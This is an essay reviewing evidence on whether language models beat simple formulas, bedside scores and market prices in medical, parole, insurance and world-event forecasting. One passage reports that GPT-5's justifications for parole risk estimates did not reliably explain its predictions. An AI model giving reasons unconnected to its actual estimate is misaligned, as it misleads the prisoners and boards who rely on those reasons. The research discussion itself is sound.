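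The language models' knowledge of medicine explains their lead. Bigan and Dufour removed the medical context by replacing the column names with codes, putting the values on a common scale and calling the outcomes 0 and 1. The language models then did about as well as the trained methods. Removing only the units made no difference. Swapping the column names, so that one measurement had another's name, clearly hurt performance on sepsis and leukaemia but very little on stomach cancer. In the stomach cancer dataset, many values were words or codes, such as a tumour stage, which a model can recognise under the wrong heading.

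The language models' raw probabilities were poor because nearly all were close to 0 or 1. Bigan and Dufour recalibrated them on the few labelled patients, and the Brier scores then matched those of the best trained methods. They did not recalibrate the trained methods in the same way, so they don't claim that the language models give better probabilities. Both own shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models.

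It is uncertain how many labelled cases a trained model needs to overtake a language model, because none of these studies tests one dataset at sizes from a handful of cases to thousands. In Bigan and Dufour's study, the trained methods had largely caught up by 50 patients, the largest number tried. Kuo and colleagues' trees, with 1,016 patients, were .04 ahead of a newer language model on a different disease. For clinical tables with 10 to 20 predictors, a trained model therefore probably matches a language model at around 50 to a few hundred cases and beats it once there are a thousand. The number depends on how well the language model's training covered the outcome and how common the outcome is.

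### Choosing tasks when there are no outcomes

An organisation with no labelled cases can't measure a model's accuracy. Ren and colleagues looked for signs of accuracy that it could check anyway.

They found that the subject of a dataset is a poor guide to how well a language model will predict from it. GPT-4o had an AUROC of .92 at predicting which critically ill patients would die in hospital, but .66 at predicting sepsis within six hours and .49 at predicting whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days. All four models had AUROCs between .44 and .50 on a public dataset of German loan applicants, and a poorly chosen cut-off can't explain those scores because AUROC doesn't depend on one. This appears to be the dataset on which Weller and Barkett's models agreed with the bank about as often as chance.

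Ren and colleagues then hid other columns of each dataset and asked the models to predict them, for 316 tasks in all. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. So a model that predicts people's income well from a survey may predict their health badly from the same survey. Part of the variation between columns arises because some are harder for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of boosted trees on the same task, the share between datasets rose to 53%.

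Asking a model how well it would do on a task didn't help much either, except to some extent with GPT-4o. The best predictor of a model's performance was the spread of its risk estimates. A model that gives nearly everyone the same risk probably can't tell who is at higher risk. Across the original 31 tasks, the spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's. GPT-4o mini averaged an AUROC of .72 across all 316 tasks, but .84 on those where its estimates had a standard deviation of at least .4, which means that most were close to 0 or 1.

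The spread doesn't show whether a model ranks cases in the wrong order. When Mistral 7B classified two varieties of rice grain, its AUROC was .27. Reversing every prediction would have raised this to .73, so the predictions reflected a real difference between the varieties but linked it to the wrong one. A wrong sign in a weighted sum causes the same kind of error. A few dozen labelled cases would usually expose it. Ren and colleagues recommend their checks only for choosing which tasks to test first.

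The 31 datasets are public, and some may have been in the models' training text. GPT-4o's AUROC of .99 on a breast tumour dataset is suspicious, since Claude could recover missing outcomes from a closely related dataset. The link between spread and accuracy could therefore be weaker on an organisation's private data.

### Equal weights need no outcomes either

The language models' best results came with 10 to 20 labelled patients, which gave the trained methods very little data to learn from. About 16% of the sepsis patients died, so a group of ten included only one or two deaths, and from these logistic regression had to estimate weights for 20 predictors. By Dawes's rule of thumb, it would need 300 to 400 patients to beat equal weights.

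An equal-weighted sum avoids the problem because a doctor can choose the predictors and their signs without any labelled cases. Putting the predictors on a common scale requires typical values for each, but these can come from patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose a table has 20 predictors, and the best possible weights give a correlation of .50 with the outcome, or 25% of the variance explained. Equal weights explain three quarters as much variance, for a correlation of .43, and a language model reaches .47. Regression has to estimate 19 relative weights, which reduces the share of variance it explains in new cases by about 19 × .75 ÷ n, where n is the number of labelled cases.

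| Labelled cases | Regression | Equal weights | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 0 | .43 | .47 |
| 100 | .33 | .43 | .47 |
| 230 | .43 | .43 | .47 |
| 500 | .47 | .43 | .47 |
| 1,000 | .49 | .43 | .47 |

With 100 cases, the language model beats regression by .14, but its added skill is only .04 because equal weights are the best simple baseline. A researcher who compared it only with regression would report more than three times its added skill. The approximation is crude for small samples, and Bigan and Dufour used a form of regression that limits the size of the weights, which loses less skill. But limiting the weights doesn't supply the information that a low platelet count is a bad sign, which the doctor and the language model both have.

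In Bigan and Dufour's experiment, language models lost their lead when all the medical context was removed. For sepsis and leukaemia, removing only the column names took away part of their advantage. From the names, a model can infer which predictors matter and whether high or low values are dangerous. A doctor would use the same knowledge to build an equal-weighted sum. Language models may also know where the normal range ends or which two results are alarming together, but only a comparison with an equal-weighted sum would show whether this extra knowledge improves their predictions.

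The researchers used these comparators:

| Study | Language models | Comparators |
|---|---|---|
| Garnelo and Czarnecki | Claude Opus 4.6 | Logistic regression and seven other classical methods |
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Boosted trees |
| Kuo and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant | Boosted trees |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-8B | Logistic regression, boosted trees and others |
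| Ren and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | Boosted trees |
| Bigan and Dufour | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | Logistic regression, two tree methods, TabPFN, TabICL |

Three of the six studies used logistic regression, and none of the comparators in the table is a unit-weighted rule or a bedside score. Leaving out these simpler rules matters most for Bigan and Dufour, whose language models won, and for Ren and colleagues, who studied zero-shot prediction, where no trained model is available. It matters little for Garnelo and Czarnecki, because their language model lost anyway and their columns had no names.

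Equal weights would not always beat a language model. A plain sum of all 20 sepsis predictors might do badly until someone dropped the weak ones and measured others, such as blood sodium, by their distance from normal. That takes expertise, and an organisation without it might do better with the language model. But these choices only have to be made once, while a language model that judges whole cases has to make them again for every patient.

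### Bedside scores

Medicine has many such rules. CURB-65, for patients with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. NEWS gives points for abnormal vital signs. HEART, for chest pain, gives up to two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. SOFA rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A nurse or a few lines of code can calculate any of these scores, and a hospital can start using one without labelled cases of its own.

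SOFA is the obvious score to compare with the language models' sepsis predictions in Bigan and Dufour's study. Their 20 predictors included nearly all of SOFA's inputs: blood oxygen, platelets, bilirubin, blood pressure, the Glasgow Coma Scale and creatinine. The researchers could have calculated something very close to it for the same 400 test patients. *Predictive value of SOFA, PCT, Lactate, qSOFA and their combinations for mortality*, a meta-analysis of other patients, reported an AUROC of .819 for SOFA in predicting death from sepsis. That is within the .78 to .94 range that the language models reached across the three datasets with ten labelled patients. Because the patients differed, these results don't show which is better, but they look close enough to make a direct comparison worth running.

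HEART can be very good at finding patients who are safe to send home. *Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales* followed 249 emergency chest-pain patients for 30 days. None of the 108 patients whom HEART rated as low risk had a major cardiac event, compared with 13 of 118 at intermediate risk and 13 of 23 at high risk. Even using only these three groups instead of the exact points, the AUROC is about .85.

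In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained TriageMaster-70B to recognise heart attacks and unstable angina from patients' vital signs and descriptions of their symptoms. On 16,428 past cases, its AUROC was .935, compared with .890 for a panel of 20 cardiologists who had the same information. They also compared it with other language models, but not with a bedside score. A shortened HEART score using only history, age and risk factors would be a fairer comparison than the full score, which also needs an electrocardiogram and a blood test that the model did not have. The comparison would show how much of the model's performance comes from a few facts that a nurse could record on a form.

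The best score to use as a baseline isn't always obvious. *Assessment of disease severity in hospitalized community-acquired pneumonia* tested eight scores on the same patients, with death in hospital as the outcome. SOFA had an AUROC of .948, CURB-65 had .726 and NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, had .572. CRB-65, which is CURB-65 without the urea blood test, had .530, barely better than chance. A researcher could therefore make a language model look excellent on these patients by choosing NEWS2 as the baseline, or poor by choosing SOFA.

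The accuracy of these scores also varies from place to place. In *Comparison of qSOFA Score and NEWS for Predicting Hospital Admission and Mortality*, a study of emergency patients in general, NEWS predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of .900. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for calculating a score on the test patients. For example, *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* combined language models' estimates with a trained neural network to predict death in severe pneumonia, and the best version had an AUROC of .78. That would be clearly better than CURB-65 if CURB-65 scored .726 on the same patients, but worse than SOFA if SOFA scored close to .948.

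## Do language models add information when the evidence is written text?

A formula can't use an interview or a nurse's note until someone has turned it into numbers. A language model can read the note directly, so it has the best chance of beating a formula when the evidence is text. Parole hearings are a good example because they produce almost no structured data, as Hong points out in a Stanford doctoral thesis on 35,105 hearings of Californians serving life sentences. The transcripts average about 10,000 words. When the research institute Stanford HAI gave that figure, researchers had mostly applied language models to passages of 500 to 1,000 words, but newer models can read a whole transcript at once.

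*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly reports that machine learning in general brings the largest gains on text, audio and video, yet that agencies rarely use advanced methods to predict crime.

A model that reads text may beat a formula because it has more facts or because it weighs them better. If the formula only lacks facts, an organisation could have someone record them and keep using the formula.

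### GPT-5 and the parole hearings

Laqueur and Copus list four weaknesses of actuarial models: they usually need structured data, miss rare details of a case, lose accuracy when outcomes are scarce, and can't give reasons for a particular prediction. A language model might do better on all four. In their test of seven models on 113 transcripts, GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than their actuarial baseline, even though it wasn't trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

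The baseline was strong. It is almost certainly the model in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022), which was built from the records of 4,168 men released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. Its 91 variables included age, race, length of sentence, time in prison and arrest history. There were about 46 men per variable, well above Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20. The model combined a regression with two methods based on decision trees. Its AUROC on men whose records were not used to fit it was .79 for any arrest within three years and .72 for a violent felony arrest.

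But 113 transcripts is a small sample. If police rearrested a third of those people, a method with a true AUROC of .79 would score between about .70 and .88 in most samples of this size. Comparing two methods on the same people removes some of this variation, but a lead of a few hundredths could still be due to chance. With seven language models tested, at least one would probably score higher than the baseline even if all of them were exactly as good as it.

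GPT-5 and the formula it was compared with also had different evidence. Some of what GPT-5 read may have come from another formula, COMPAS, whose scores New York's parole board uses. The Vera Institute of Justice reviewed 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in denial and reported that most of the prisoners had low-risk scores, so commissioners probably mention the scores in at least some hearings. If GPT-5 used them, part of its performance came from COMPAS.

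### Better facts or better weighing?

Coding a few predictors from the same transcripts, such as job offers, housing plans and recent prison offences, and adding them up with equal weights could show why GPT-5 did better. Equal weights would be suitable because 113 cases are too few to fit weights for more than about six or seven predictors. If the sum matched GPT-5, the model's contribution would have been reading the transcripts, which a clerk could also do.

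Another test would put GPT-5's estimate and the baseline's prediction into the same regression. The gain from combining them would depend on how strongly they correlate with each other. Suppose each correlates .45 with rearrest. If they correlate .5 with each other, their equal-weighted sum correlates about .52 with rearrest. If they correlate .9, the sum correlates only about .46, because GPT-5's estimate mostly duplicates the baseline's prediction.

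The closest evidence comes from low-security correctional facilities, where residents write messages to praise or correct one another. *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn between 80,000 and 120,000 of these messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Predictions of reoffending were 30% more accurate with the embeddings than with only the facts recorded before residents arrived.

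Nath and colleagues then had a language model sort the messages into a small number of classes that people had defined, and the classes kept the predictive power. So here a few coded predictors captured most of the useful information in the text. The comparison favours the text in one way, because residents wrote the messages during their stay, after the other facts were recorded. A stronger baseline would include their disciplinary records, since prison offences were one of the three predictors in the Pennsylvania parole equation.

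Adding variables coded from text can also change how much the other predictors seem to matter. Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to turn the speech of parole candidates into variables, and adding these changed the weights of crime type, race and age. But they modeled the board's decisions, so the study can't show whether speech helps predict rearrest.

### Hospital notes

*ClinicRealm*, published in final form in 2026, is a much broader test. It compared 15 language models with 11 conventional models and five older BERT-type text models, which researchers usually train further on local notes. Most of the data came from one Boston hospital, and each test set had 200 patients.

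In the fairest test, models predicted death in hospital using only the notes doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours after admission. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of .908 and GPT-5 had .898, both without labelled cases. The best of the older text models, GatorTron, reached .880 after training on local notes. Its developers had also included notes from this database in its original training text, which should have helped it. But only 20 of the 200 patients died, so DeepSeek-R1's lead of .028 over GatorTron could easily be due to chance.

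The benchmark did not test a formula on the same patients' first-day vital signs, so we don't know whether the notes added any information beyond the numbers the hospital already had.

The language models' lead was larger in other tests, which used discharge summaries. For predicting readmission within 30 days, OpenAI's o3-mini-high had an AUROC of .876, while GatorTron had .760 in an earlier version of the study. However, the supplement to *ClinicRealm*'s earlier version shows that the older models read only the first 512 tokens of each summary (perhaps 400 words), while the prompted language models could read up to 8,192 tokens. Much of the gap may therefore come from how much text each model could read.

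The choice of language model mattered just as much. In that earlier version, DeepSeek-V3 had an AUROC of .873 for readmission, while DeepSeek-R1 had .582, only slightly better than chance, although both were given the same summaries. R1 was slightly better at predicting death, so a hospital that chose between them on that basis would have picked the much worse model for readmission.

Doctors write discharge summaries after the patient has died or gone home, so identifying deaths from these summaries is not really prediction. The researchers removed words such as "deceased" and "expired", but they acknowledge that the summaries still leak the outcome and call the task document classification. AUROCs of nearly .98 on this task are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict deaths in advance.

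The readmission test may have a milder form of the same problem. It used the same 200 patients, including the 17 who died in hospital, and it counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If the 17 in-hospital deaths also counted, they made up about a third of the 53 positive cases. Even if o3-mini-high had ranked all 17 perfectly, its AUROC for the other 36 would have been about .82, which is still good.

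### Where the conventional models still won

The next table gives AUROCs for predictions from notes and from structured records, such as vital signs and laboratory results, for the same patients. The conventional models were trained on data from 8,750 other patients.

| Method | Evidence | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Notes | .976 | .863 |
| GPT-5 | Records | .813 | .657 |
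| GPT-5 | Both in one prompt | .920 | .738 |
| Best conventional model | Records | .943 | .825 |
| Best trained combination | Both | .956 | .822 |

On records alone, conventional models beat GPT-5 by .13 AUROC for death and .17 for readmission, which fits the earlier evidence on tables. With only ten labelled patients, the best conventional model's AUROC for death fell to .800, while GPT-4o reached .860. But some outcomes are so easy to predict that even a tiny sample is enough. On records of COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Wuhan, a conventional model fitted to ten patients reached .994, and no language model matched it.

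The last two rows are the closest the benchmark comes to adding text to an existing formula. For death, a trained network that combined records with GatorTron's reading of the notes gained .013, which is small given that the summaries leak the outcome. For readmission, combining the records with notes read by HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical language model further trained on local notes, lost .003. These results don't prove that the notes had little to add, because both language models were much worse at reading them than the best ones. The benchmark did not include the most informative combination, which would add a language model's estimate from the notes to the best conventional model's prediction from the records.

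The gain would probably be small for some outcomes. Adding notes improved Liu and colleagues' logistic regression only a little, and Zhan and colleagues' regressions on the words in discharge summaries performed nearly as well as their language model. Counting words is crude, but it takes very little computation and lets a formula use some of the information in the text. *ClinicRealm*'s older text models are more sophisticated than word counts, but a model that can process only the start of a document may be a weaker baseline than one that counts every word in it.

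### The same facts written as sentences

A language model could also help a formula without adding new facts, because it encodes what words mean. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) tested this on French car insurance in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*. They used a template to turn each customer's data, such as the driver's age, region, vehicle and claims history, into a short description. An embedding model converted the description into a list of numbers, and a standard statistical procedure condensed the list. A Poisson regression then predicted the number of claims, as is common in insurance.

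The description contained only facts already in the table, so any gain had to come from representing them more usefully. An ordinary regression treats regions or car brands as unrelated labels. It also misses combinations, such as a young driver with a powerful car in a dense city, unless an actuary adds them by hand. An embedding can place similar labels close together and reflect combinations of facts.

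Blier-Wong and Kusmenko fitted the regressions to samples ranging from a few hundred policies to several hundred thousand. The version with embeddings beat the ordinary regression, especially when data were scarce. With larger samples, which did better depended on the embedding model and on how many of its numbers the researchers kept. One would expect this if the embedding supplies background knowledge that a regression could learn from enough cases. An actuary who had chosen good combinations in advance might have captured part of the gain.

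Background knowledge did not help in another test with no text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge of reoffending would add information to a table of ordinary facts about defendants whose cases went to different judges. A score based on the model's predictions was put into a logistic regression with all the original facts and the predictions of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The score was not statistically significant, so the test gave no evidence that the model added information to the other predictors. The test was hard because none of the original facts, including criminal history, predicted reoffending well in these data.

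In both studies, the formula had every fact that the language model had. The insurance result suggests that knowledge of words can partly replace labelled cases, but the result for defendants suggests that this knowledge can't make up for facts that predict very little.

### Reasons that don't explain the prediction

With text, a language model can also generate an explanation based on the details of the case, which a risk score can't do. But Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner who received one might therefore work on the wrong problem before the next hearing. A board also couldn't rely on the justifications to check whether race or a commissioner's opinion had influenced the estimate.

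In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the reasoning of the best language model for each task on a scale from 1 to 5. The reasoning about readmission from discharge summaries scored 2.80 for accuracy and safety, although the best AUROC on that task was .876. The reasoning about death scored 4.30, but the notes for that task leaked the outcome. A model can therefore predict well but give poor reasons, and its reasons can seem convincing partly because the document makes the outcome easy to guess.

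The clinicians also examined 60 false alarms, in which the model predicted an outcome that didn't happen. In 17 of them, at least one clinician found that the model had cited wrong data or invented an illness. Clinicians found no such errors in the 39 correct predictions they examined. Factual errors in an explanation might be a useful warning sign, which a person could find by checking the record. This check would not help with GPT-5's problem in the parole study, where a reason can be true and still have little to do with the estimate.

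### Do interviews tempt language models too?

Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse against formulas when they had interview data. New York parole records offer another test of whether interviews help human judges. If commissioners noticed signs of danger that the 91 variables missed, the people they refused to release should later have been arrested more often than the model predicted. Laqueur and Copus checked 6,784 men who were denied parole and later released when their sentences ended. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately and slightly underestimated their violent arrests.

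The commissioners may have picked up a little information about violence, but not much about arrests in general. Their decisions were also only weakly related to predicted risk. The law lets them consider other things, such as the seriousness of the original crime, so their decisions are not a clean test of their ability to predict.

A language model might handle an interview better because it would read only the transcript, so a handshake or tone of voice couldn't sway it. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a small comparison on invented case descriptions, the AI models agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and they gave higher risk ratings overall. The models emphasised criminal history and other fixed facts, while the experts emphasised recent improvement and the chance of rehabilitation. The models' approach is closer to that of the federal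 parole score, which relied heavily on a prisoner's past. But the cases had no outcomes, so nobody can tell which group was right.

Other results suggest that extra material can mislead a model. GPT-5 predicted less accurately from the Boston patients' notes and records together than from the notes alone. The records were relevant, but GPT-5 used them badly, much as a clinician might give more weight to a vivid interview than to a better predictor. Records in list form worked best when placed before the notes, while records written as sentences worked better after them.

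The French insurance study found a related weakness. The predictions changed when the researchers added any field outside the usual template, including fields that should not have affected the price. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko conclude that insurers would have to control the wording strictly. A parole board can't control the wording of a hearing that way, because the conversation may cover any topic.

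Researchers could test directly whether transcripts add information by giving a language model each prisoner's administrative record, then the record and the transcript together, and comparing both sets of predictions with later arrests. If the transcript improved the predictions, they could repeat the test with a short list of coded facts in place of the transcript, to check whether the rest of the conversation had added anything.

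## Do language models forecast world events better than the market price they are shown?

Prediction markets already provide strong public forecasts of many world events. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the traders put the chance at about 36%. Anyone can copy that number for free, so a language model adds value only if its forecasts are more accurate than the price.

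By August 2026, the large majority of entries on ForecastBench, a leading benchmark for AI forecasts of world events, had done significantly worse than the market price. One AI system and a group of expert human forecasters had done better than the market price, though the evidence for the AI system is weaker than it looks.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to rule out look-ahead leakage by using only questions about future events, whose answers nobody knows when forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, releases new questions every two weeks, and teams have 24 hours to submit probabilities. A program updates the leaderboard each night as answers become known.

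Half of ForecastBench's questions are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these sites collect forecasts instead of trades, but ForecastBench treats the crowd's probability as a price on all of them. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from public data on subjects such as conflict, the economy and share prices. For example, one might ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years away.

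The organisers record the price of each market question ten days before forecasts are due, and forecasters, including the human ones, can see it. One of the benchmark's superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

The organisers score forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. In March 2026 they began publishing it as a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier) × 100. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, warn that the index is not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

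They also described the index as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged that this was wrong. The error doesn't change the ranking, because the organisers average the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

Entries from different months answer different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, they take a forecaster's Brier score on each market question and subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. They average these differences, add back the market's average Brier score over all the questions and convert the total to the index.

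### What copying the price would score

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that this adjustment creates a natural baseline, which the leaderboard doesn't display. A forecaster who submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. On 11 August 2026 the market's average Brier score was 0.0769, which has a square root of 0.277, so that forecaster's index would be 72.3.

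But the price in the prompt is ten days older. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 questions with known answers, and the older one's Brier score was 0.0076 higher. Adding that to 0.0769 gives a score of about 0.0845, or an index of 70.9, for repeating the price in the prompt.

| Forecaster | Brier score, adjusted | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | .250 | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | .235 | 51.5 |
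| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price (median) | .102 | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | .085 | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | .077 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | .060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best AI system on market questions | .055 | 76.6 |

A model can easily do worse than the market price even after seeing it. Suppose the market is well calibrated and prices an event at 90%. Copying the price gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. A model that says 80% without any new information scores 0.04 nine times in ten and 0.64 the other time, or 0.10 on average. In general, moving a distance d away from a calibrated price without new information worsens the expected score by d². The typical run with the price scored .017 worse than copying, which is what a model would lose by moving every forecast 13 percentage points from the price without new information.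 Human judges make a similar mistake when they treat too many cases as "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding a rule.

### The 527 entries

Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 market questions with known answers. Many of these entries are the same model with different prompts. For each entry, Dominus redrew its questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score depended on luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

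The correction matters because a few entries out of hundreds will look good by chance. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. If all 90 were equal, about two would still appear to beat the market, and two did. The superforecasters were ahead of the market by .0173 (p = .017), where p is the chance of a lead at least that large if there were no real difference. Cassi, a system that searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, was ahead by .0220 (p = .004).

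Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for ranking above the superforecasters on the leaderboard, and picking the best of hundreds of entries still lowers its p-value. Cassi's future forecasts would be a better test.

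Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer. That is a harder test, so some of the 442 might not be significantly worse than the older price in the prompt. The two leaders beat the older price by a wider margin than the newer one, about .030 for Cassi and .025 for the superforecasters. The test is still sensible for systems that search the web, because they could have looked up a newer price. On index scores alone, without a significance test, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than the older price and 239 did no better than the newer one.

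Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can judge the analysis only by its contents. They can derive the two copying scores from the published formula and rerun the counts using the public forecasts and scoring code. A separate analysis of the same data reached a similar conclusion about the models.

### What the models add to the price

The organisers run their own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. In 2,916 such pairs from 30 rounds, the price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points and helped in 29 rounds. Without the price, the models did little better than always forecasting 50%.

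These runs include both old and recent models, so they provide little evidence of how well the best systems of 2026 would forecast without a price. The experiment did not include outside teams' systems, which can use search and several models at once.

Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested whether model forecasts contain useful information that the market price lacks. A plain comparison of scores could miss such information, because a model can be less accurate than the market and still add to it. The researchers fitted one formula that predicted the outcome from the price alone and another that used both the price and the forecaster's probability, then measured how much the forecast improved the fit. Any extra predictor improves the fit a little by chance, so they subtracted the improvement they would expect from a useless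 one.

Across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts, the models raised the probability given to what actually happened by about 0.1% on average, compared with about 9% for the superforecasters. Models released in 2026 did no better than those from 2024.

The human figure is much less certain because it comes from 23 people in a single round in July 2024. On the same 56 questions, the gap between the models and the superforecasters was about 9%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19%. Entries from outside teams did slightly better than the organisers' models, at about 0.4%, but nearly all of that advantage came from one round. The researchers build forecasting systems, though it isn't obvious which result they would have preferred.

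The two analyses disagree about the market's accuracy on the superforecasters' questions, though both find the superforecasters more accurate. Vaticinus Research reports Brier scores of .131 for the market price and .087 for the superforecasters' median, while Dominus reports .100 and .083. The most likely reason for the difference is that Vaticinus Research used the older price. If so, the superforecasters were much more accurate than the price they saw and modestly more accurate than the price ten days later.

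In the same round, the market price had a Brier score of .069 on the larger set of questions that the models answered, better than all 130 of the organisers' model set-ups. The best set-up, which used GPT-4o, scored .100. It had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15.

Some models repeat the price they are shown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the organisers' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of .994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. According to Dominus, one anonymous system among the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. That alone doesn't prove copying, because half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where a competent independent forecaster would often end up close to the price anyway.

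### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language model, and the leading models did about as well as members of the public. Superforecasters were still modestly ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model, in the October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). When the organisers introduced the Brier Index in March 2026, they extended the trend and projected that models would match superforecasters around May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

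The announcement came in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents three pieces of evidence:

- Systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The p-values for a difference were .41 for Cassi, .16 and .15 for xAI's entries, and .14 for Google DeepMind's.
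- Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.
- On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters.

A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. With few known answers, a system slightly worse than superforecasters could easily get a p-value of .14. The institute acknowledged that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the rankings could change as more answers came in, and that the results suggested parity more than an AI lead.

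Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week later. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objects that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in July 2024, where people mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate than individuals. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can also be answered largely from databases.

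The objection about the old forecasts is fair, but the difficulty adjustment partly answers it. Each side's score is its lead over the market on its own questions, so the 2024 and 2026 questions need not be equally hard. The comparison still assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in both years, and the human score is based on only 57 questions.

Good Judgment also complains that the institute's announcement ignored copying. It cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI was as accurate as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better, and gives the example of a September 2025 rate cut, to which they assigned a 100% probability while the market was in the low 90s. One success is weak evidence.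 If the market was at 92%, being certain improved the Brier score by only .006, and would have worsened it by about .15 if the cut had not happened.

Scores from different dates are also easy to misread. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. It fell because the market's average Brier score, which is part of everyone's index, rose by 37% as harder questions were settled. But the best AI system did improve relative to the market. In April the top AI entry scored 75.8, slightly below the 76.3 for copying the due-date price. By August Cassi's newer entry scored about four points higher than copying that price.

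Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* draws on a survey from early 2026 in which several forecasters expected this kind of dispute. One warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. That round would come closest to settling the argument if people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time with the same information, as Good Judgment proposes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

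### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, already runs a contest of this kind, called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answer a random sample of the questions that AI bots answer. According to Metaculus, the professionals answered 99 questions in spring 2026. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Because the human forecasts are recent and the people can work together, the contest avoids two of the weaknesses that Good Judgment found in ForecastBench. However, Good Judgment does not consider the Metaculus professionals equivalent to its own superforecasters.

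Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team and picks them using only questions that the professionals did not answer. This is sound, because a team picked on the test questions would include some bots that did well on them by luck.

For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. A score of 0 means the two probabilities were equal, and a score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

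| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
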